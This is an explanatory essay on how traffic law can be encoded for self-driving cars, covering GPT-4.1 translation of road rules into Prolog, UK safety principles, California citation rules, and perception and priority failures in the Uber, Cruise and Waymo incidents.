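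Twenty rules are too few to show that the four-stage method is better. The two methods that started from ordinary English got different results on only five rules, and the four-stage method was right on four of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about three times in eight. The model was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so newer models may make fewer errors.

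One of the rules that all three methods got wrong applies to the delivery truck. A pedestrian crossing a road with a solid line may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. Germans drive on the right, so a vehicle coming from the left in that lane must have crossed the line. The person at the truck's bumper could therefore step out beyond the truck without expecting a car that has pulled out to pass it. A system without this rule could treat crossing the line as ordinary overtaking and miss the reason for extra care.

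Zin and colleagues report other weaknesses that match the problems with translating the British statute by hand. The model produced conditions such as "safe distance" without specifying what distance is safe. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, because basic Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It captured many exceptions that began with "unless", but did not reliably establish which of two conflicting rules should take priority. A developer would still need someone with legal knowledge to check every rule, although checking a draft may take less time than writing one.

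A month later, *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) presented a system for checking safety rules against traffic forecasts. The researchers wrote the two example rules by hand in Haskell, another programming language, so the system does not translate legal text. One rule identifies the vehicles in front of the car, and the other requires the car to stay at least two seconds from colliding with them.

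In one example, a self-driving car travelling at 5 m/s must choose between two lanes, each with a vehicle about 5.5 metres ahead of the car's front bumper. The vehicle in the left lane is also doing 5 m/s, so the car would never catch it. The one in the right lane is doing 2 m/s, and the car would reach it in about 1.8 seconds. The system therefore approves the left lane and rejects the right. Each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

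Labzhaniia and colleagues report no error rate, and they leave for future work a proof that the system computes its results correctly. The system also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant acceleration. It can quickly check whether a car keeps to two seconds, but someone else has to decide whether the law requires two seconds.

These projects are hard to compare because they define correctness differently. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* reports that Bhuiyan encoded Queensland's overtaking rules as defeasible rules and asked domain experts to interpret simulated overtaking scenes to see whether the system judged them correctly. That tests what the rules do in traffic, while Zin and colleagues checked whether the code matched the text. A translation could pass one test and fail the other. For example, code that copies "safe" into a condition called "safe" matches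 the text, but the car can't use it to decide whether to overtake.

Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious approach. Legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English, which software always converts to logic in the same way. Because the software makes no interpretive choices, any misreading of the law comes from the experts, and other people can read what they wrote.

### A general standard instead of exact rules

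Lawmakers can also set a general standard of driving without listing every manoeuvre. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already judges human drivers by this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes.

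In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards proactively, taking particular care around vulnerable road users, and interacting safely with emergency services. The draft does not rank them. If a firefighter waves a car across a solid line to keep it off a hose, the principle on emergency services covers this instruction, but exception (h) does not mention firefighters. Unless another exception applies, the car would have to break either that principle or the one on obeying traffic law.

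A general standard can cover situations that no one wrote a rule for, such as approaching the school in Santa Monica, where the posted limit did not settle whether 17 mph was slow enough. But developers can't be sure in advance what an assessor will conclude. When the department asked for evidence on what "careful and competent" means, most respondents listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, and no clear definition emerged.

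The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they meet such a target, and a fair benchmark would have to account for different kinds of road. Collision figures would also be available only after the cars are in use, too late for the decision to authorise them. The department therefore proposes to assess the cars' behaviour, and British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to do this. The Dutch vehicle authority is working on a similar assessment and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

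An assessor can compare a recorded drive with this standard, but can't judge each command while a planner is issuing ten a second. Developers still have to choose distances, speeds and exceptions. Regulators can use the standard to reject those choices if the car drives carelessly, even if it follows every rule it was given.

The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of correspondence with a parliamentary committee by Beyond the Vote (2026).

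### When a driverless car breaks the law in California

Until July 2026, police in California could give a driverless car a parking ticket but could not cite it for running a red light, because the rules on moving violations applied to human drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new regulations on 28 April (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Since 1 July, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue the manufacturer a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" under the procedure in the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

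These notices carry no fine, according to the motoring site Wheelfront, although many news reports called them tickets. The company must report the incident to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there was a crash, according to Tarantas News' *California’s New Autonomous Vehicle Rules Close Regulatory Loophole* (2026). Repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually stronger penalties, up to the loss of the company's permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. A ban from freeways, like the one it imposed on Waymo, is a limit on location.

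Penalties for the whole company make more sense here than a fine for each offence. A human driver's misreading of a sign is usually weak evidence about other drivers, but if a driverless car wrongly applies an exception, every car running the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation. One notice can therefore reveal a fault in thousands of vehicles, provided the company and the DMV look for the cause.

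The system could also make companies too cautious about using lawful exceptions. An officer can see a car cross a solid line, but may not see the obstruction or hand signal that justified it. A car that waits behind a truck is less likely to lead to a notice, even if it holds up the street. A company that wants its cars to use the exceptions therefore needs them to record which exception they relied on and what they detected, so that it can answer a notice with evidence.

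## Rules applied to a misread scene

A car's record of what it detected can justify crossing a line only if the car detected the right things. Every rule depends on predicates, conditions that are true or false of the scene, such as "this object is a pedestrian". Suppose the car at the delivery truck follows this sensible rule:

G ( a person is within 3 metres of the car's path → speed stays below 15 km/h )

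Suppose a self-driving car must slow down if it is passing close to a person. The software mislabels a person as a hand truck, and the car drives past at 40 km/h. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The planner has no record of a person, so it gives the trajectory a perfect score and logs full compliance. Rereading the rule would not reveal the fault, which is in the label. If the software instead mistakes a hand truck for a person, the car slows down unnecessarily and loses a few seconds.

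The software can misidentify an object, as in this example, but it can also be wrong about where the object is going or what has just happened. It might recognise the person but predict that she will stay at the bumper when she is about to step out. Or the car might hit her as it passes, and the software might classify the impact as a scrape against the truck. It would then apply the rule the designers wrote for scraping a truck.

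### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph under computer control. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of risk as a contributing factor.

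Uber's system forecast an object's path from its label and its previously detected positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, as if the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Response |
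|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane | None |
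| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The system was designed to avoid vehicles and bicycles as well as pedestrians, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned a path around an object it could not identify, so none of these labels made it acceptable to hit her. The wrong labels mattered because they led to wrong forecasts of her path. A bicycle in the next lane usually stays there, and a stationary object in the next lane is no threat, so until the last 1.5 seconds every forecast placed her outside the car's path. Each time the system changed her label, it discarded its record of her movement across the road, which was the best evidence against those forecasts.

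Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The system was not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it continued to label them a pedestrian. The NTSB's report is inconsistent about why the system never labeled her one. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while another says the system could identify pedestrians but was not designed to account for jaywalking.

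Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Uber even used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### One second without braking

When the system finally recognised the emergency, it waited one second instead of braking. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, but did not alert the operator. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

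After that delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car was going 39 mph just before it hit her. Rules that score a collision only as yes or no have the same flaw, because they don't count a slower impact as better than a faster one.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but had still increased its braking at the permitted rate, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised that rate to 20 m/s² each second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

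The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated twenty variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The woman would have walked clear of the car in seventeen of the simulations, and the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

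After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

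### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, seriously injuring her.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. According to Exponent, the Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. The Cruise car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

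The car had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. Its mistake at this stage was failing to anticipate that she might enter the lane, which Exponent counts as a contributing factor. Exponent also says that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But its figures leave about two seconds between that collision and the last moment for effective braking. A human driver would probably have needed that time to react, but a computer can react faster.

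The car moved a second time because its software misclassified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the software detected collisions and selected the car's response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software wrongly classified the woman as having hit the side of the car, so it selected the pull-over response.

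According to the analysis Cruise released, the software had relied on an inaccurate track of the woman's position. Its stored map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car had already stopped in that lane, as the manoeuvre required, but because of the map error the system did not treat the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed put despite misjudging the impact.

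Following the collision rule, the car moved off and reached 7.7 mph. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped because a general wheel check, unrelated to pedestrians, found one rear wheel turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault.

Outsiders cannot fully check this account. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Cruise says in its summary that the findings match its internal analysis, but this agreement is not independent confirmation.

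### Why pulling over caused further harm

Pulling over after a crash is usually a good idea, because a car stopped in traffic may be hit again or block an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught against it. Cruise's software chose to pull over partly based on where the impact appeared to be, and Cruise's published account describes no separate check that the space beneath the car was clear. A person is less likely to be underneath the car after a side impact, but the software had mistaken this impact for one, so the rule moved the car when it should have stayed still.

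Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. That driver would not have needed to know which part of the car had hit the pedestrian. A safer rule would therefore keep the car still after it hits anything that might be a person, unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath. The car might block a lane unnecessarily for a while, but that is better than risking dragging someone. The rule would still need an exception for places where stopping is very dangerous, such as level crossings.

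Cruise recalled the software in all 950 affected systems and said that with the update, the car would have stayed stopped. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision was about 5% to 39%, so even a diligent company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault.

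### Rules that ignore labels

The Tempe crash suggests an obvious remedy, which is to apply the rule to any object, whatever its label. If the rule at the delivery truck were to slow down for anything near the bumper that could be a person, the car would slow for the woman even if the software classified her as a hand truck.

Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing what to do after a collision. Exponent therefore concluded that the car's intermittent recognition of the woman made no difference to that choice. The car still moved after the collision because the software had misjudged her position and the kind of impact.

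In the Tempe crash, a rule covering every object would have helped only if the car's forecasts had also not depended on how it labeled each object. A car can forecast an object's path without identifying the object, as long as it keeps a record of how the object has moved. It can also allow for every position a person could reach, an approach used for pedestrians in some safety proofs.

A rule that ignores labels applies even to plastic bags and clouds of steam. A car that brakes hard for every bag will annoy its passengers and may get hit from behind. Without labels, the car also can't rank hitting a person as worse than hitting a bin. The label-free rule therefore works best as a minimum, with stricter rules for anything the car recognises as a person.

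### Choosing a braking threshold

Instead of asking whether the shape at the bumper is a person, a rule can use the probability that it is one and make the car stop above some threshold. Suppose a fleet meets 16,400 unclear shapes beside stopped trucks, and the software's probabilities are accurate:

| Probability of a person | Shapes | Actual people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
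| 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold means that the cars miss fewer people but stop needlessly more often:

| Stop at or above | People missed | Needless stops | Extra needless stops for each extra person detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 100 | – |
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 1 |
| 20% | 300 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 5% | 100 | 4,900 | 19 |
| 1% | 0 | 14,800 | 99 |

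Lowering the car's stopping threshold from 90% to 50% is worthwhile, because it adds only one needless stop for each extra person the car stops for. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds 99 needless stops per extra person. A car that stops for every shape misses nobody, but it makes 14,800 needless stops in order to stop for 1,600 people.

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless stop. If p is the probability of a person, stopping is worthwhile when:

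p × cost of missing a person > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

A car that fails to stop for a person rarely hits them. Suppose it hits one in 2,000 of the people it fails to stop for, because they step out, and the designer counts a hit as 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Failing to stop for a person is then 50 times as bad as a needless stop, so the car should stop when the probability that a shape is a person is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The cars should stop for the shapes with a 5% chance of being a person and drive past those with a 1% chance. They then drive past 100 people, and the chance that they hit one of them is about one in twenty.

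Someone has to justify the figure of 100,000, which, like the weights used to add up penalties, sets how much one bad outcome counts against another. If the designer counted a hit as being as bad as a million needless stops, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%, and the cars would stop for everything in the table.

Hard braking can also cause crashes. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking, but the figures show why Uber worried about false alarms. Uber's mistake was to delay all emergency braking by one second and rely on an operator it had not warned.

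A designer can reduce false alarms with less of a downside by requiring several readings in a row above the threshold. With ten readings a second, waiting for the third delays the car's response by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels about 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. That delay is acceptable if the shape is far away, but not if it is close.

Rules about distance can also use probabilities to allow for measurement error. Suppose the required gap is 1.5 metres and the car measures 1.7, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The true gap then has about a 16% chance of being too small. Requiring a measured gap of 1.9 metres cuts that chance to about 2%.

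### Where the probabilities come from

The threshold calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate. If 500 of the 10,000 shapes rated at 1% were people, a fleet using the 5% threshold would miss 500 people instead of 100, and no one could tell from the software's output.

Conformal prediction, one method that Manas and colleagues survey, gives each object a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers run the software on objects whose true labels they know, then choose the score a label needs to be included so that the sets contain the true label in, say, 95% of cases. For a new object, the software might return "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car can apply the pedestrian rules whenever "pedestrian" is in the set.

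Large sets of possible labels would trigger almost every rule, so researchers try to shrink them. Manas and colleagues describe a version that checks an object's type, location and action against stored facts about how these go together, and removes combinations that make no sense. On two collections of driving video, it made the sets up to 80% smaller and up to 30% more consistent, and they still contained the true label at the guaranteed rate.

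That guarantee applies on average, to scenes like those used for calibration. A method that is right 95% of the time overall could still fail most of the time on people pushing bicycles across dark roads, if they are rare in the data. The store of facts could also bring back the fault in Uber's system. If it includes the claim that pedestrians belong on pavements and crosswalks, the software may remove "pedestrian" from the set when someone is walking in a traffic lane.

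Another system in the survey uses the rest of the scene to infer what the sensors may have missed. Its first guess was right 87% of the time on real driving data. This could help with a person hidden behind the truck, although a wrong guess would make the car slow down when no one is there.

The survey also covers a method for checking whether a small change in the camera image could alter the conclusion a system draws from its rules. The method calculates the range of outputs such changes could produce. An exact check would take too long for large systems, so the method uses an approximation, which cannot settle every case. It also deals with small changes to images the developers already have, whereas the woman in Tempe was a kind of case that Uber's designers had not allowed for. None of these results measures how often a perception error would make a car break a traffic rule, which is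 what a regulator would want to know.

### Slowing when uncertain

The car at the truck can slow down instead of stopping or driving past at full speed. With the illustrative delay and braking used earlier, it needs about 17 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 3.3 metres from 20 km/h. Covering 30 metres at the lower speed takes about three seconds longer, plus the time spent braking and speeding up. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to observe the shape. It makes sense for many of the 5% shapes, for which a full stop would nearly always be unnecessary.

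To do this, the system has to recognise that it is uncertain. In Tempe, the changing labels were a clear sign of uncertainty. The label had changed three times by 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres from where it hit the woman. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² from that moment would have stopped it in about 67 metres.

Such a rule is easy to write after the crash. To know whether it is practical, a developer would have to count how often the car changes its labels for bushes, signs and parked bicycles on an ordinary drive. If the labels changed every few hundred metres, the car would keep slowing down unnecessarily.

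Slowing down when uncertain also doesn't help if the software is confident but wrong. If it is 99.9% sure that a person at a stopped truck's bumper is a hand truck, the car has no reason to slow unless another rule requires it to slow near any stopped truck. That rule would be cruder, but it would depend only on recognising the truck, which is much larger and easier to see than the person.

After a collision, the equivalent of slowing down is to stay still and ask for remote assistance. A person looking through the side camera might have spotted the woman's legs under the Cruise car. But people can misread scenes too. One remote assistant did, and sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. The car should therefore need positive evidence that the space beneath it is clear before it moves, no matter who advises it to go.

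## When two sound rules produce unsafe driving

A designer who requires a car to stay still after a collision will probably also require it to keep out of an ambulance's way. Each rule makes sense alone, but if an ambulance comes up behind the car while someone may be trapped underneath, the car can't obey both, and following the wrong one could kill that person.

Waymo has reported real failures of this kind to NHTSA. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States, even just for a software update, files a report on the defect and the remedy. Waymo's reports describe what its cars did wrong and, in broad terms, why. They don't disclose how the software encodes priorities, so an outsider can't tell whether it uses weights, a ranking, a learned model or something else.

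### Cars that moved off beside school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers in all fifty states must stop. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, which is considerate when a bus is trying to pull out into traffic.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how stopping for school buses conflicted with not impeding priority vehicles. A car would stop, or start to stop, for a school bus with its signals on, then move off while the signals were still on because the software determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car had little reason to make way for the bus itself, because a bus stays stopped while children are boarding.

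The yielding features already existed, but Waymo says the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as being in a priority vehicle's way during school bus encounters, and the older yielding features then made the car move.

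The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on before the stop arm had folded back. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA reported that October that the fleet drove two million miles a week. At that rate, there was about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Cars must also have passed buses without being cited, but a developer could still have driven test cars a long way without seeing the fault.

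Waymo says the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of other vehicles' way over "appropriately remaining stationary" when a school bus has its signals on. The word "appropriately" doesn't settle what the car should do if it is blocking an ambulance with its siren on while children are boarding. Staying put is probably right, since the bus will leave soon and a child may be crossing. But the report doesn't specify a response, and someone at Waymo had to choose one.

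### A corrected priority and a missed signal

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after seeing a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo car came out of a side street, facing the right side of the bus, and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

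Waymo said at the time that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to CNA's *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety*. That fault differs from the one in the recall. The Atlanta incident happened on 22 September, the date of Waymo's first known event, but the recall report gives no location and describes a car that slowed rather than stopped. The two accounts may therefore describe different cars.

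The distinction matters because a new priority fixes only one of these faults. Here is a simplified version with two rules, which illustrates the logic and does not describe Waymo's software:

1. If a school bus has its signals on, the car must stay still.
2. If the car is impeding a priority vehicle, it must move.

Suppose the signals really are on. What the car does depends on what its software detects and on which rule ranks higher:

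| Software detects the signals | Software concludes the car is impeding a priority vehicle | If moving ranks higher | If staying ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stays | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | Moves | Stays |
| No | Yes | Moves | Moves |
| No | No | Moves | Moves |

Reversing the priority helps only when the software detects the signals and concludes that the car is in the way. If it misses the signals, the first rule never applies, so its priority makes no difference. The car then drives on even if no other vehicle needs the space.

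A designer could deal with missed signals by making the car treat every stopped school bus as loading until it has good evidence that the signals are off. With this rule, the car in Atlanta would have waited in the side street even if it couldn't see the lights. But a car following it would also wait for empty buses parked at the kerb, unless it had some way to tell that they were parked.

### The wrong answer in Austin

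A self-driving car that is unsure can ask a person. One of Waymo's cars did so in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the company finished installing the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped at about 7:55 in the morning with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way on a road with no central barrier, was the first vehicle to stop.

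Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, another vehicle passed it on the right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

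The car handled the scene correctly until it received a wrong answer to a factual question, whether the school bus's signals were on. The software then treated the signals as off, so the high priority it gave to waiting for school buses had no effect.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not cover whether the car's own cameras had detected the stop arms. If they had, a stricter rule for accepting advice would have kept the car where it was. Such a rule could let a car accept "yes, the signals are on" from an assistant immediately, but accept "no" only if its own sensors agreed. The car would sometimes wait too long beside a parked bus, but that is much less dangerous than driving past children.

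### What followed the recall

Some of the trouble around school buses continued after the correction. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December 2025, after the company said it had fixed the problem (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children got on and off buses, and says the company refused. Waymo believed its update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

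Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations, fewer than the total for Austin alone, because it includes only those the company linked to the yielding fault. The others presumably came later or had other causes, which a change of priority might not have fixed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's software fix for school bus incidents had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software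 Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that a query is not a finding.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was in general use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query about fifty weeks after that. If there had been ten incidents a week before the correction and two a week afterwards, there would have been 90 before and 100 after. Most incidents would then have followed the correction, even though it cut the weekly rate by four-fifths. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet also complicate the comparison.

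But those hundred later incidents would still need an explanation. Waymo's figure doesn't explain them, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and somebody decides to act on it. Both statements could also be true, since later updates could have fixed whatever the first update missed. NHTSA is right to ask what caused the incidents after the remedy.

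### Freeway road works

Waymo's next recall over conflicting priorities covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes thirteen events that occurred in two places.

Six of the events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs closing the entrance ramps and drove past them into planned road works. Waymo doesn't mention priorities in describing these events, so they appear to be simple perception errors.

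On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. It doesn't identify the hazards or say how many cars had each fault.

A wrong priority could easily produce this behaviour. Suppose a lorry drifts towards the car on a freeway, and the lane on the other side is coned off and looks empty. A collision-avoidance rule favours moving between the cones, and for a second or two that may be the best choice. But once the lorry is no longer a threat, the car should slow down and leave the closed lane. If another hazard, such as fast traffic in the open lanes, keeps outranking the closure, the car will stay among the road workers. Ranking the closure above every other hazard would also be wrong, because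 the car would then let the lorry hit it rather than enter an empty lane.

Passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride in May his car passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, "and it sped up" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo's remedy included new software meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. The software also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones, added measures to avoid planned closures, and expanded the scope for remote assistance. All its driverless cars had the software by 29 June. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the company had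 started returning to freeways four days earlier and announced at the end of July that public rides would resume, beginning in Phoenix.

### The November incidents

The problem continued even after a remedy that addressed both recognition and priority. On 5 and 6 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. These incidents led to California's freeway ban.

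In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police anyway. There may be no cones, signs or closed lane, just a slow vehicle with empty road beyond it, which are normally good conditions for overtaking on a freeway.

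The summer remedy may have had a gap. Waymo said it had improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but reports of the Interstate 280 incident mention no construction zone. If the improvement depended on that condition, it may not have applied there. Riggs says more broadly in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context".

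California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless freeway operations on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions, and it wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

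On 19 November, Waymo filed its recall over closed freeway lanes. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the company reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy the next day.

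### When an instruction drops out of view

Waymo filed another recall the same day, concerning situations where police officers direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. NHTSA (2026) published a crash report that probably describes the same collision, though the exact date is missing. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin at 8 mph and caused property damage but no reported injuries.

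A rule about police signals can fail this way if the software checks it afresh at every moment:

G ( an officer is signalling stop → the car stays still )

When a passing van hides the officer, the "if" part becomes false and the rule no longer applies. The ordinary rule about entering a clear junction then decides what the car does. Ranking the officer's instructions above everything else would not help, because by then the software has no instruction to rank. The rule needs to remember the signal:

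G ( an officer signals stop → the car stays still until an officer releases it )

This version covers the passing van, but if the officers leave without waving the car on, the car will wait at the junction forever. A designer could add that the car may proceed after a minute with no officer in sight, or that it may ask a remote assistant. Each addition can fail in its own way, as the assistant's answer in January showed.

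Waymo's published accounts don't reveal whether its rule had this form. The company finished updating its cars for the problem on 6 November.

### Slowing for a flood

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 followed a different kind of failure, because the software had detected the danger. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached floodwater it could not safely cross. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed and kept going. The defect, which affected 3,791 vehicles, was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for such water.

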